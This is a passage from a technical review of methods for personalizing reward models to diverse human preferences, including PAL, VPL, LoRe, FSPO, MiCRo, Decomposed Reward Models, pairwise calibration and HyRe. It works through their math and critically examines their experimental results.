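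Training fits the prototypes, each user's weights and the space. A small neural network defines the space, taking a larger model's representation of the text as input. In another version, the prototypes depend on the prompt, so the model can represent a user who wants short factual answers and long stories. For a new user, developers learn only that user's weights and keep everything else fixed.

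These weights describe how one person blends the reward functions, whereas the weights in an ordinary mixture describe disagreement between people. In the earlier question about sleep, 65% of choices go to the short answer under a 70–30 mixture of two opposed reward functions. One person who blends the same two functions 70–30 has a moderate preference for the short answer, with a reward gap of 0.8, and would choose it 69% of the time.

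On synthetic data with several true prototypes, Chen and colleagues found that PAL predicted choices about seven percentage points better with multiple prototypes than with one. But the extra prototypes could reduce accuracy when each user gave too few answers, because each one adds another weight to estimate for every user, and with little data those weights mostly fit noise. A developer who tries to represent diversity with a few answers from each person can therefore serve everyone worse than with a single reward function.

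A second experiment used Anthropic's Persona dataset, which labels statements by whether someone with a given personality would agree. Chen and colleagues simulated 10,000 users for each of two to six interests, such as art, mathematics and music. Accuracy on new questions for users seen in training approached 100% as the number of prototypes reached the true number of interests.

The main test used 1,000 answers from each training user, and other versions used as few as 75. Models with more prototypes needed more answers from each new user to learn that user's weights. Each simulated user had exactly one interest and answered without error, so the groups were unusually easy to find and no user needed a blend of prototypes.

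Results on real people were much weaker. In a dataset of Reddit summaries compared by paid workers, PAL predicted 59.3% of the workers' new choices with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues blame the data collection. The workers followed a strict rubric, and the researchers kept only workers who agreed with the researchers often enough. Such a rubric measures how well people apply the researchers' criteria, so it removes much of the disagreement that PAL is meant to find.

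Chen and colleagues found similarly little disagreement in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of comparisons between generated images. People agreed on 94.4% of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one person had judged. PAL could find strong disagreement when the researchers introduced it artificially. They added color filters to the images and simulated two groups with opposite color preferences, and PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model.

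Even so, a rubric can't fully explain the results on summaries, where PAL still failed to predict about 40% of choices. Workers may have been inconsistent, or PAL's inputs may have lacked the features that workers disagreed about. Those inputs came from a fairly small, general-purpose text model, and adding prototypes can't recover differences that its representation leaves out.

### A continuous code for each user

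*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPL, a method that doesn't require choosing a number of components. A neural network called an encoder turns a person's comparisons into a code, which is a list of numbers. A reward model then takes the code and a response as input. It gives the same response similar rewards for people with similar codes, without assigning people to groups.

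The encoder produces a probability distribution over possible codes, which can be wider when a person's answers leave more doubt. Training aims to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average log-probability of the person's choices − divergence of the code's distribution from a standard distribution.

The first term rewards codes that help predict choices, and the second keeps the codes from becoming needlessly specific to each user. Once the encoder is trained, developers can compute a new user's code from a few answers without refitting anything.

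Poddar and colleagues tested VPL with simulated users who answered between two and eight questions from a fixed set. The users chose according to the UltraFeedback scores described earlier: one always preferred the response that GPT-4 had rated more helpful, and another the one it had rated more honest. With a reward model based on GPT-2, VPL correctly predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a single reward model. With Llama 2, the figures were 76.4% and 47.2%.

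The single model could hardly do well in this test because the researchers removed every pair on which the two users agreed. If each user judged half of the remaining pairs, no model without information about the user could exceed 50% on average. Ordinary datasets contain many comparisons on which people agree, so VPL's improvement over the single model would be much smaller there. With four simulated users, one for each of UltraFeedback's attributes, VPL's accuracy fell to 61.5%, compared with 53.5% for the single model.

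These simulated users also never made mistakes, so one answer was enough in principle to tell the first two apart. To imitate less consistent people, Poddar and colleagues reversed some of the answers given to the encoder. VPL still did better than the alternatives when they reversed a quarter of the answers, and longer sets of answers improved its results. When they reversed half, the answers contained no information about the user, and VPL did no better than a single reward model.

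Poddar and colleagues name the lack of large, realistic datasets from diverse users as a key limitation. Later researchers tested VPL on real people, with disappointing results.

### Low-rank reward models

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies an idea from film and product recommendations. It treats rewards as a table with one row for each user and one column for each response. If each user's row is a weighted combination of a few shared rows, the table has low rank, and a system can fill in most of it from a small number of answers.

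For user i, the reward for a response y to a prompt x is

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁R₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂R₂(x, y) + … + wᵢ_B R_B(x, y),

where R₁ to R_B are reward functions shared by everyone, and the user's weights are never negative and sum to one. LoRe learns the shared functions and the weights together. For a new user, it keeps the functions fixed and fits only the weights.

This is close to PAL. In the earlier example, the squared distances from the user's ideal point at 7 to the two responses were 1 and 4, a difference of 3. Averaging the two prototypes' squared distances with the same weights gives 22 and 25, also a difference of 3. This equivalence can fail in PAL's fixed-prototype version because of its neural network, but Bose and colleagues note that the prompt-dependent version is a special case of their formula.

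LoRe is much simpler to train because it adds only one linear layer to an existing reward model. With five shared functions and 643 training users, it has about 24,000 trainable parameters, while PAL and VPL have more than two million in Bose and colleagues' experiments. They chose the number of functions, between 2 and 50, based on accuracy on held-out data.

They tested the methods on three datasets. The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly for people who weren't in the training data. The last row uses the larger of two training sets for the Reddit summaries.

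| Users | Answers per new user | One reward function | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated, with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| 643 real, from PRISM | about 4 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |
| 20 real, comparing Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |

The simulation suited LoRe especially well. Bose and colleagues gave each simulated user a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is the form LoRe assumes. They built the comparisons from each user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses out of eight, which left out most close calls.

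PRISM provides stronger evidence because its users were real people from many countries who chose what to talk about. A gain of 10 points from about four answers per person is large. VPL and PAL did worse on new users than a single reward function did, even though PAL matched LoRe on people in the training data. With only about 2,500 training comparisons, the larger models may have memorized details about particular users that didn't help with anyone else.

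LoRe's accuracy for new users rose as they supplied more answers, which suggests that the weights captured something about each person. Giving every user someone else's weights would test this further. If accuracy barely fell, most of LoRe's accuracy would come from the shared functions. Bose and colleagues ran VPL and PAL mostly with their original settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap with LoRe.

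Personal tastes may not explain all of LoRe's advantage on the Reddit summaries. With 100 answers from each training user, LoRe beat the single reward function by 5.6 points, averaged over training users and new ones. With 150 answers, the lead fell to 2.8 points, mainly because the single function improved. So some of the original lead came from how efficiently the two methods learned from limited data, and the lead might shrink further with more answers.

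Still, LoRe gained more on these summaries than PAL did in Chen and colleagues' tests. Bose and colleagues used a large reward model to represent the text, which may have preserved differences that PAL's smaller input model missed. They also kept only workers with at least 50 annotations. The 40 who remained had judged about 4,000 pairs each on average, and few other datasets have that much data per person.

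LoRe can succeed at personalization without recovering subgroups, because different components can be blended to give the same predictions. Suppose every user's weights on two reward functions lie between 0.3 and 0.7. A developer could replace the two functions with a 70–30 blend and a 30–70 blend of them, then adjust everyone's weights so that every prediction stayed the same. Unlimited answers from each person would reveal that person's rewards, but not which two shared functions were the real ones.

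### Answers as part of the prompt

Few-shot preference optimization (*FSPO*; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts a person's past comparisons into the language model's prompt, followed by a new question. It needs neither components nor a separate encoder. During training, the model learns to predict some of a user's choices from others by the same user. Repeating this across many users teaches it to adapt to someone new without further training.

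The training data need only an identifier that links each user's comparisons. In use, the number of answers can vary as long as they fit in the prompt. For a given set of questions, N binary answers can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, so four answers allow 16 and eight allow 256. Similar or inconsistent answers would reduce the useful number.

In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user, such as "family-oriented", and then uses it to answer the question. The user can read and correct this description, unlike a component or a numerical code. Training this step requires a correct description to compare with the model's. Singh and colleagues had one for every training user because they created the users themselves.

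They generated more than a million preferences from synthetic users because collecting enough real data would have been slow and difficult. When a user's description was too vague to imply a clear preference, they had a language model add detail until the description implied one. This produces consistent training data, but real people often have no clear preference, even when described in great detail.

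FSPO's responses beat those of an unpersonalized model 87% of the time on average in tests with synthetic users. In a controlled study with real people, they won 70% of the time on open-ended questions. These win rates come from comparing complete responses, so they can't be compared with LoRe's accuracy at predicting choices. The human result is still encouraging because it shows that a model trained on synthetic users can adapt usefully to real ones.

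FSPO's results are weaker evidence that existing comparisons contain the values of many groups, because FSPO learned what kinds of people there might be from synthetic data generated by a language model. Real users' answers only selected among those kinds. FSPO could therefore still serve a group badly if the synthetic data represented it badly, even if many real people belonged to that group.

Collecting more answers from real people would help, but it is expensive. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to spend a limited budget for human answers when an AI simulator labels the remaining comparisons. Its method estimates where the simulator is likely to be wrong and can give priority to people whose preferences the simulator represents poorly.

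When 20% of comparisons had human labels, policies trained on the combined data closed 75–86% of the gap in prediction quality between training on only AI labels and training on only correct ones. The "human" labels in these policy experiments came from synthetic personas, which answer every question. With real people, the savings would also depend on whether those with the least predictable preferences were willing to answer more questions than everyone else.

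## Fitting components to anonymous comparisons

When comparisons are anonymous, an algorithm can't look for patterns across one person's answers. It has to separate the components using other information, which could be the prompt, the features that a language model computes from the text, or several people's judgments of the same pair.

### MiCRo's first stage

MiCRo begins by fitting a mixture to binary comparisons alone. Shen and colleagues take an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters and freeze it. For a prompt x and a response y, the frozen model produces a list of numbers, the features φ(x, y). Each component is a linear head, a weighted sum of these features:

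rₖ(x, y) = uₖ · φ(x, y).

A router, which is a small neural network, takes the prompt and outputs a weight fₖ(x) for each of the K heads. Training adjusts the heads and the router together to minimize the average, over all comparisons, of

−log Σₖ fₖ(x) σ(rₖ(x, chosen) − rₖ(x, rejected)) + 0.5 Σₖ fₖ(x) log fₖ(x).

The first part is the usual loss, applied to the mixture's predictions. The second part is the negative entropy of the weights, which is lowest when all the weights are equal. Shen and colleagues add it to keep one head from dominating the mixture.

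Suppose there are two heads, and on some type of prompt the first always gives the chosen response a probability of 0.88 and the second gives it 0.12. Without the entropy term, the router would learn to put all the weight on the first head. With it, the loss is 0.35 when the weights are equal and 0.13 when the first head has all the weight. The loss is lowest, at about 0.05, when the first head has a weight of 0.87. The second head therefore keeps about an eighth of the weight even on prompts where it is always worse.

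The router's only input at this stage is the prompt, so two people who ask the same question get the same predictions, as with ArmoRM. The mixture can represent their disagreement, but the router has no input that identifies which of them is asking.

EM-DPO, Chidambaram and colleagues' algorithm for linked comparisons, instead assumes that the prompts people see are independent of their type. Each component therefore has the same weight on every prompt, and only a person's choices provide evidence of which component they belong to. This assumption suits annotators who receive random prompts better than chatbot users, whose questions probably depend on what they value. MiCRo's weights can reflect that dependence.

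They can also vary for reasons unrelated to who is asking. Suppose everyone likes short answers to factual questions and long stories. If the frozen features record a response's length but not whether that length suits the prompt, no single linear head can represent this shared taste. A mixture of two heads can represent it if the head that favors short responses gets most of the weight on factual questions and the head that favors long ones gets most of the weight on requests for stories. The mixture would fit well even though neither head would correspond to a subgroup.

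### What the entropy term decides

When each prompt has only two responses, the likelihood depends on a single predicted probability per prompt, and many mixtures predict the same one. In the earlier example about car-free streets, 57.6% of choices favored the argument for expansion. Two heads can produce that figure in several ways:

| Description | Reward gaps | Weights | Predicted share | Entropy term |
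|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters and opponents | 2 and −2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 57.6% | −0.337 |
| Supporters and indifferent people | 2 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 57.6% | −0.250 |
| Everyone leans slightly in favor | 0.31 and 0.31 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 57.6% | −0.347 |

All three descriptions fit the comparisons equally well, so the choice between them depends on the entropy term, which measures only how even the weights are. A divided population scores better on this term than a mostly indifferent one, whichever is true, and two identical heads score better than either.

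More prompts narrow the possibilities, because each head uses the same coefficients on every prompt. They would rule out the third description if the reward gaps varied enough. But they can't separate the first two, because opposite preferences cancel out on every prompt. The heads learned in training therefore depend on the frozen features, K and the entropy term, as well as on people's choices.

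Shen and colleagues tried several values of K, the number of heads. Too few heads reduced accuracy, while extra heads did little harm because redundant ones tended to receive low weights. They suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated. Accuracy was similar over a range of K, so we can't infer the number of subgroups from it.

The disagreement in their main experiments came from the five attributes rated in HelpSteer2, not from different people. For each attribute, they labeled the response with the higher rating as chosen, then removed the attribute's name, so the attributes served as the hidden "subpopulations". One pair of responses could produce up to five comparisons with conflicting outcomes. They removed pairs on which every attribute agreed, which left about 23,500 training comparisons.

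The five heads fitted to these comparisons fell into two clusters: three did best on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and two did best on complexity and verbosity. The method succeeded in separating hidden criteria, though the researchers had made the disagreement unusually prominent. Prompt-dependent weights contributed little to this separation, since the best heads were on average only 1.1% more accurate than the best heads of a mixture with fixed weights.

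### Decomposed Reward Models

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, obtain a large set of reward functions without training any of them. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs). For each comparison, they compute the difference between the features of the two responses:

z = φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected).

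They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to summarize high-dimensional data. PCA finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction w defines a reward function, w · φ(x, y), and the opposite direction defines its reverse. A model with 2,048 features gives 2,048 directions.

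Here is an example with only two features, length and warmth, and four comparisons:

| Comparison | Chosen minus rejected, length | Chosen minus rejected, warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 |

In the first comparison, someone chose the longer and warmer response. In the second, someone chose the shorter and colder one. The differences average to zero, and their covariance matrix, the average of zzᵀ, is

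Σ = [2.5 1.5; 1.5 2.5].

PCA finds the eigenvectors of this matrix, which are the directions that it stretches without turning. They are (1, 1)/√2, with a variance of 4, and (1, −1)/√2, with a variance of 1. The first gives a reward function that favors longer, warmer responses, and the second gives one that favors longer, colder responses. Of the two people who made the first two comparisons, one would need the first function and the other would need its reverse.

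Suppose the second person had chosen the other response. The difference changes from (−2, −2) to (2, 2), but zzᵀ stays the same because the minus signs cancel. The choices can therefore affect the result only through the average difference, which PCA normally subtracts first. That average is now (1, 1), and subtracting it leaves the same two directions but lowers the variance of the first from 4 to 2. That direction becomes less prominent because people agree more that longer, warmer responses are better.

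The directions therefore mostly describe how responses differ from one another. If responses varied greatly in a feature that nobody cared about, PCA would rank that feature highly. Luo and colleagues point out that a weighted sum of the directions can express any preference that is linear in the features, but so can a weighted sum of any 2,048 independent directions.

To motivate the method, the DRM paper derives an approximate link between PCA and reward-model training. It centers the differences so that their average is zero and adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the training objective. For small t, it approximates 1 − σ(t) as ½ + ct and arrives at the eigenvector equation Σw = (2λ/c)w. The paper leaves c unspecified, but c = −¼. The equation is then Σw = −8λw, and because a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, the only solution is w = 0. Centering has removed any overall preference, so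 a single reward function has nothing left to learn. The derivation therefore doesn't justify DRMs, and the case for them has to rest on how well they work.

### How well the directions work

Luo and colleagues computed the directions from about 550,000 comparisons from datasets including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They tested the 100 directions with the highest variance on five criteria from RPR, the dataset in which a stated context determines the preferred response. With the features of a 2-billion-parameter reward model, the best direction for humor was 96.4% accurate, compared with 69.0% for a single trained head. The best direction for user-friendliness reached 79.8%, compared with 50.6%. On scientific rigor, both scored 88.1%.

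Picking the best of 100 directions on the test data inflates these scores. If 100 reward functions ranked about 90 pairs at random, the best would be right roughly 63% of the time. The results for humor and user-friendliness are well above that, so some directions track these criteria.

In a fairer test, the researchers used five labeled comparisons per criterion to set weights on all 100 directions, then did the same with 100 random directions. The table shows average accuracy on RPR. Where they tried two kinds of random direction, it shows the better result.

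| Source of features | One trained head | Random directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B reward model | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B language model | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

The principal components did best in every row. With the smallest model, they gained 18.6 points over a single head, but random directions, which contain no information from the 550,000 comparisons, gained 13.4. Most of the principal components' gain must therefore have come from the features and the five labels, which the single head didn't use.

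The last row is better evidence for PCA, because the features came from a language model that nobody had trained as a reward model. Random directions did worse than a single head, while principal components did five points better. Luo and colleagues describe the gain over the single head as 26%, but it was about 7%. The 26% figure matches the gain over random directions.

### Matching shares instead of recovering groups

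Pairwise calibration, the goal that Halpern and colleagues set, requires only that a mixture reproduce the observed shares. Let p*(a, b) be the share of people who prefer response a to response b, and let αⱼ be the weight of reward function rⱼ. The mixture's share is the total weight of the functions that rank a higher:

p̂(a, b) = Σⱼ αⱼ × 1[rⱼ(a) > rⱼ(b)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A mixture is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p*)² is at most ε, over prompts and over pairs of responses that a base language model generates.

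In a Bradley–Terry mixture, a single component can give a response a 65% chance of being preferred. Here, each reward function favors one response outright, so a response gets a 65% share only if the functions that favor it have a combined weight of 0.65. If some annotators had no preference and picked at random, a calibrated mixture represents their indecision as disagreement between reward functions.

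Halpern and colleagues use only the order of the rewards because the order largely determines what a policy does after training. In the sleep example, a single reward function with a gap of 0.63 predicts that about 65% of choices favor the short answer. But if the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the trained policy chooses the short answer over the plan 99.8% of the time. Drawing at random from policies trained on a calibrated mixture keeps both answers in use.

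But even a perfectly calibrated model can misrepresent what people like best. Suppose residents rank three proposals for car-free streets: broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change.

| Ranking, best first | Population | Calibrated mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, exemptions, no change | 50% | 30% |
| Exemptions, broad, no change | 30% | 50% |
| No change, exemptions, broad | 20% | 0% |
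| No change, broad, exemptions | 0% | 20% |

Both columns split evenly between broad expansion and exemptions, and in both, 80% prefer each proposal to no change. The mixture is therefore perfectly calibrated. Yet broad expansion is the first choice of half the residents but only 30% of the mixture. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that correcting it would require richer data, such as people's favorite from a larger set of responses.

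### How hard calibration is and how many functions it takes

For a single prompt with m possible responses, there is a perfectly calibrated mixture of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward functions, or 46 for ten responses. But according to Theorem 1 of Halpern and colleagues, no algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated mixture in polynomial time unless P = NP, even if it knows the exact preference share for every pair.

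Calibrated mixtures are hard to find because some sets of shares are impossible. For example, 90% of people can't prefer A to B while 90% prefer B to C and 90% prefer C to A. Those shares add up to 270%, but each person's ranking can satisfy at most two of the three preferences, so the total can't exceed 200%. With many responses, such conflicts are much harder to detect. The proof shows that a fast way to find calibrated mixtures would give a fast way to detect these conflicts. That in turn would give a fast solution to the NP-hard problem of finding the ranking that violates the fewest of a given list of pairwise preferences.

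Approximate calibration takes surprisingly few functions. Theorem 2 proves that some mixture of k = ⌈1/(4ε)⌉ reward functions is ε-pairwise calibrated, however large the population is. The proof resembles an opinion poll. Draw k people at random and give each person's reward function a weight of 1/k. For any pair of responses, the expected squared error is

p*(1 − p*)/k ≤ 1/(4k) ≤ ε.

If random draws achieve this error on average, at least one draw must achieve it. A typical error of 10 percentage points corresponds to ε = 0.01 and takes 25 reward functions, while an error of 5 points takes 100. With eight functions, the theorem guarantees only that the typical error is at most about 18 points. It doesn't provide a way to find the functions, because a developer can't observe people's reward functions and so can't draw from them.

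A mixture can also have a small average error while leaving out a minority. Removing reward functions with a total weight of 0.1 from a perfectly calibrated mixture and rescaling the rest changes no share by more than 10 points. The mixture therefore still meets the standard of ε = 0.01, even though it no longer represents a tenth of the population. Halpern and colleagues use similar reasoning to justify removing reward functions that are far from most people's views.

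Theorem 4 concerns learning from a limited sample. If n people judge each pair, the measured error is expected to exceed the true error by the average of p*(1 − p*)/n, because the observed shares are noisy. This excess is the same for every mixture, so minimizing the measured error is still a sound approach. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error from N pairs is within

√(2d′ log(eN/d′)/N) + √(log(1/δ)/(2N))

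of its expected value for all mixtures of k functions at once. Here d′ = 20(d + 1)k log(2(d + 1)k), and d measures how flexible the reward functions are. If the functions are linear in 4,096 features, d is at most 4,096, and with eight functions d′ could be about 7 million. The bound would then fall below 1, the largest possible error, only with nearly 40 million pairs. The theorem establishes that calibration is learnable in principle but guarantees nothing for datasets of realistic size.

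### Fitting one reward function at a time

Since an exact search is impractical, Halpern and colleagues build the mixture in stages. They train the first reward function to predict the observed shares. For each pair, they then subtract the mixture's share from the observed share to get a residual, and they train another function to fit these residuals. They add this function to the mixture, recalculate all the weights, and repeat. They stop after a fixed number of functions or when the error on validation data stops improving.

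Suppose 65% of people prefer the short answer on one prompt and 90% prefer it on another. The first reward function favors the short answer on both, so the mixture's predicted share for the short answer is 100% on each prompt, and the residuals are −0.35 and −0.10. These residuals push the second function toward the long answer on both prompts. The best weights for the two functions are then 0.775 and 0.225, which give a predicted share of 77.5% on both prompts.

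The residuals are now −0.125 and 0.125. A third function learns to favor the long answer on the first prompt and the short answer on the second. With weights of 0.65, 0.10 and 0.25, the three functions match both shares exactly. The third function corrects the errors of the first two, and its pattern of preferences may not match any person's.

As written, the training formula for later functions depends on which response comes first in the pair. If the order is random, averaging over the two orders makes the function's target one half plus the residual, which gives the directions in this example.

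### Experiments on calibration

Halpern and colleagues fitted eight reward functions to each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B. They compared the mixtures with the best possible single reward function under their definition, which always favors the majority's choice. If the majority's share on a pair is m, this function's squared error is (1 − m)². On every dataset, mixtures of two to four functions had a lower error on new prompts than this single function, and the improvement leveled off at around six functions.

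This limit is easier to beat than it looks. Take any reward function and its exact reverse, and give them equal weights. The mixture's share is 50% on every pair, so it contains no information about what people want. Its squared error is (m − ½)², and

(1 − m)² − (m − ½)² = ¾ − m.

The uninformative mixture's error is therefore below the limit whenever the average majority share is below 75%. The last column of the table shows the limit minus this error, using the average shares that Halpern and colleagues report.

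| Dataset | Judges | Average judgments per pair | Average majority share | Limit minus error of a 50–50 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 4.0 | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | Reward models | 10 | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | People | 7.6 | 84% | −0.09 |

On MultiPref, a mixture could beat the limit by a wide margin without learning anything. The average majority of 63% is puzzling, since four people flipping coins would produce 69%, but the way the researchers handled ties may explain it. The uninformative mixture would still beat the limit if it were 69%. The result on the Reddit summaries is more convincing, because a 50–50 mixture would do much worse than the limit there.

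The researchers also checked whether the reward functions differed. Each function ranked 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts, and the researchers measured how similar the rankings were on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Scores for pairs of functions ranged from −0.33 to 0.69 on MultiPref and from 0.22 to 0.50 on the Reddit summaries. The functions clearly differed, but training each one on the errors of the others would make them differ even if those errors were mostly noise.

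The responses each function ranked highest give some idea of how the functions differ. For a prompt about whether the Bible is based on facts, the top responses of the first five functions were all cautious and neutral, but they varied in length and in how much they emphasized faith or historical evidence. The researchers chose this example by hand. All the candidate responses came from one language model, so they may not have included a firm answer, even if some function would have ranked one highest.

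### The price of several judgments

In practice, pairwise calibration needs several people to judge the same pair. The theorems would allow a single judgment, which is an unbiased but very noisy measure of the share. On an evenly divided pair, sampling noise alone gives a squared error of 0.25 with one judgment and 0.0625 with four. Halpern and colleagues used only pairs with at least two judgments, which excluded most of the Reddit summaries and left 3,217 pairs.

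MultiPref has four judgments on each of its 9,413 pairs, or about 37,700 in total. A dataset with one judgment per pair could cover four times as many pairs with the same effort. Many existing datasets are also unsuitable because they contain only the majority's verdict.

If people must judge the same items anyway, recording who gave each answer can help. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) trains sets of models to match the spread of labels that annotators give to a text. Tying each model to one annotator worked best on two datasets where every annotator had labeled enough examples to show a stable pattern. It helped less on a dataset with 670 annotators and uneven coverage, where each model had little to learn from, and on one with only three annotators, which limited the set to three models. The annotators labeled texts rather than comparing responses, but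 the same tradeoff probably applies to preference data.

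## Matching a user to a component, and the labels this needs

A mixture needs weights for each new user before it can serve them. LoRe and PAL fit these weights to the user's own answers, whereas MiCRo's second stage relies on a written statement of what the user wants. HyRe, a rival method, instead uses a few labeled comparisons from each new user or task.

### The Hedge update

In MiCRo's second stage, Shen and colleagues freeze the heads and retrain only the router. Each training example is a comparison together with a context. In one RPR example, the prompt is a request for a house layout in HTML and CSS, and the context is a request for clear, easy-to-follow instructions. The router now takes both the prompt and the context as input.

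The team uses Hedge, a standard algorithm for combining several predictors. It shifts weight toward the heads that gave the actual choice a high probability:

new weight of head k = ωₖ pₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ ωⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ).

Here ωₖ is the head's current weight, pₖ is the probability it gave to the choice, and τ is a temperature that controls how sharply the weights change. Suppose three heads start with equal weights and give the choice probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. With τ = 1, each new weight is the head's probability divided by the sum of all three (1.5), which gives 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. EM uses the same calculation to estimate which component a person belongs to.

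The router then learns to produce these new weights from the prompt and context, and its output becomes the starting point for the next round. Training ends after ten rounds. A new user needs to supply only a context, not comparisons.

The experiments used much lower temperatures, 0.0001 for training on RPR and 0.001 for the other main tests. At 0.001, the formula raises each probability to the 1,000th power. The head at 0.8 then gets practically all the weight, and even a head at 0.79 would get only about three millionths as much. So for each example, the router learns to pick the head with the largest reward gap in the right direction.

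This can favor heads that give extreme probabilities over heads that are more accurate. Suppose one head gives every actual choice a probability of 0.7. Another gives 0.9 to two thirds of the choices and 0.1 to the rest, and the router can't distinguish the two groups from the text. The second head gives the higher probability in two thirds of the examples, so the router learns to give it a weight of two thirds. The mixture then gets a third of the choices wrong, although the first head alone would get every choice right. At a temperature of 1, repeated updates would move all the weight to the first head.

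### Reweighting from a few choices

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) sets the weights directly from labeled choices. Its method, HyRe, trains 100 heads on a single base language model, all with the same comparisons. It adds the output of a fixed random network to each head to keep the heads from becoming identical. The heads add only 0.03% to the size of a 2-billion-parameter model.

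HyRe adapts to a new user without further training. It counts how many of the user's labeled comparisons each head gets wrong and weights the head in proportion to e^(−errors). If three heads make 3, 5 and 8 errors on 16 comparisons, their weights are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01.

Counting errors limits how much any one label can lower a head's weight. If a head gave the chosen response a probability of 0.001, its log loss would be 6.9, which would divide its weight by 1,000. HyRe's rule, which counts errors, divides the weight by 2.7 for the same mistake. On one test of whether reward models prefer refusals to harmful answers, ten labels raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% when Lee and colleagues counted errors, but only to 62.3% when they used log loss. They also found that at temperatures of 0.1 or below, the weight concentrated on one head and extra labels helped little. MiCRo's router can still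 average over many examples, so its low temperatures may not have the same effect.

Luo and colleagues adapt HyRe's rule for their principal components but use the average log loss instead of the total number of errors. An average doesn't grow with the number of labels, so more labels make the estimate steadier but don't further concentrate the weight on the best-fitting components.

Adapting a reward model with very few labels can also make it worse. On RewardBench, the smaller of the two reward models that Lee and colleagues started from scored 88.4%. HyRe scored 86.5% with one label for each type of task, 88.5% with five and 89.7% with ten. The "users" in this test were benchmark categories, each with its own standard of a good answer.

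HyRe can only combine the preferences of its existing heads, and the weights are never negative, so if every head prefers the longer of two answers, no weighting will favor the shorter one. On the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, reweighting raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, while a model trained on that half reached 73.3%. Reweighting did not help on four datasets where the inputs had changed but people's preferences had not.

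HyRe starts every user with equal weights. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, learn a better starting point. Their model uses a weighted sum of shared reward functions, as LoRe does. In training, they adapt the model to each user from a few comparisons, then adjust both the starting weights and the shared functions so that the adapted model predicts that user's other choices better. Users who are hard to predict count for more in this adjustment, which keeps the starting point from suiting only the majority. The team reports that the method consistently beat earlier ones at adapting from a few comparisons.

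### MiCRo's results

For each attribute, Shen and colleagues gave MiCRo's router 50 comparisons with contexts, or 250 for HelpSteer2's five attributes and 450 for the nine they used from RPR. They gave HyRe 16 labeled examples per attribute from the test data, or 80 for HelpSteer2 and 144 for RPR. The table shows the average accuracy across attributes. Its last two rows use the published scores of the individual heads.

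| Method | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward function | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| ArmoRM | 71.1% | 84.0% |
| HyRe with its own heads | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| MiCRo's heads, weights from the router | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| MiCRo's heads, weights from HyRe's rule | 78.8% | 89.7% |
| Best MiCRo head for each attribute | 81.1% | 92.1% |
| One MiCRo head for all attributes | 77.4% | 77.1% |

MiCRo beat the single reward function by 2 points on HelpSteer2 and 16 on RPR. It came close to ArmoRM on RPR, although ArmoRM is larger and was trained on detailed ratings. ArmoRM may have done poorly on HelpSteer2 partly because it corrects for length, while the verbosity test counts the more verbose response as correct.

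The best-head scores come from Shen and colleagues' evaluation of the first stage, and they are optimistic because the best head was chosen using the test data. Still, the router scored ten points lower on RPR, which shows how much accuracy can be lost in matching. On creativity, one head reached 90.3%, but the routed mixture scored 62.9%, below the single function's 68.1%. Tripling the budget to 150 examples per attribute raised the routed score to 66.7%.

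HyRe's rule got much better results from the same heads with fewer labels. Its task was easier, because it received labels for each attribute separately, while the router had to infer what mattered from the context. But the router's tendency to favor emphatic heads may also have contributed to the gap.

The last row suggests that much of the improvement on RPR didn't require personalization. One of MiCRo's ten heads scored 77.1% when applied to every attribute, so using it alone would provide about 11 of the 16 points gained over the single function. This estimate is optimistic in the same way, because the head was chosen by its test scores.

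### Why the baseline on RPR was weak

The single function's 65.9% on RPR depends heavily on its training data. Shen and colleagues also trained models on other datasets and tested them on RPR:

| Training data | Single reward function | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| Preference-700K | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

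The single function did worst when trained on RPR itself, where the labels contradict each other if the model isn't given the contexts. Training on Preference-700K, a pool of about 700,000 comparisons from eight sources, produced a much better single function. Even the MiCRo model trained on RPR beats that function by only about 2 points.

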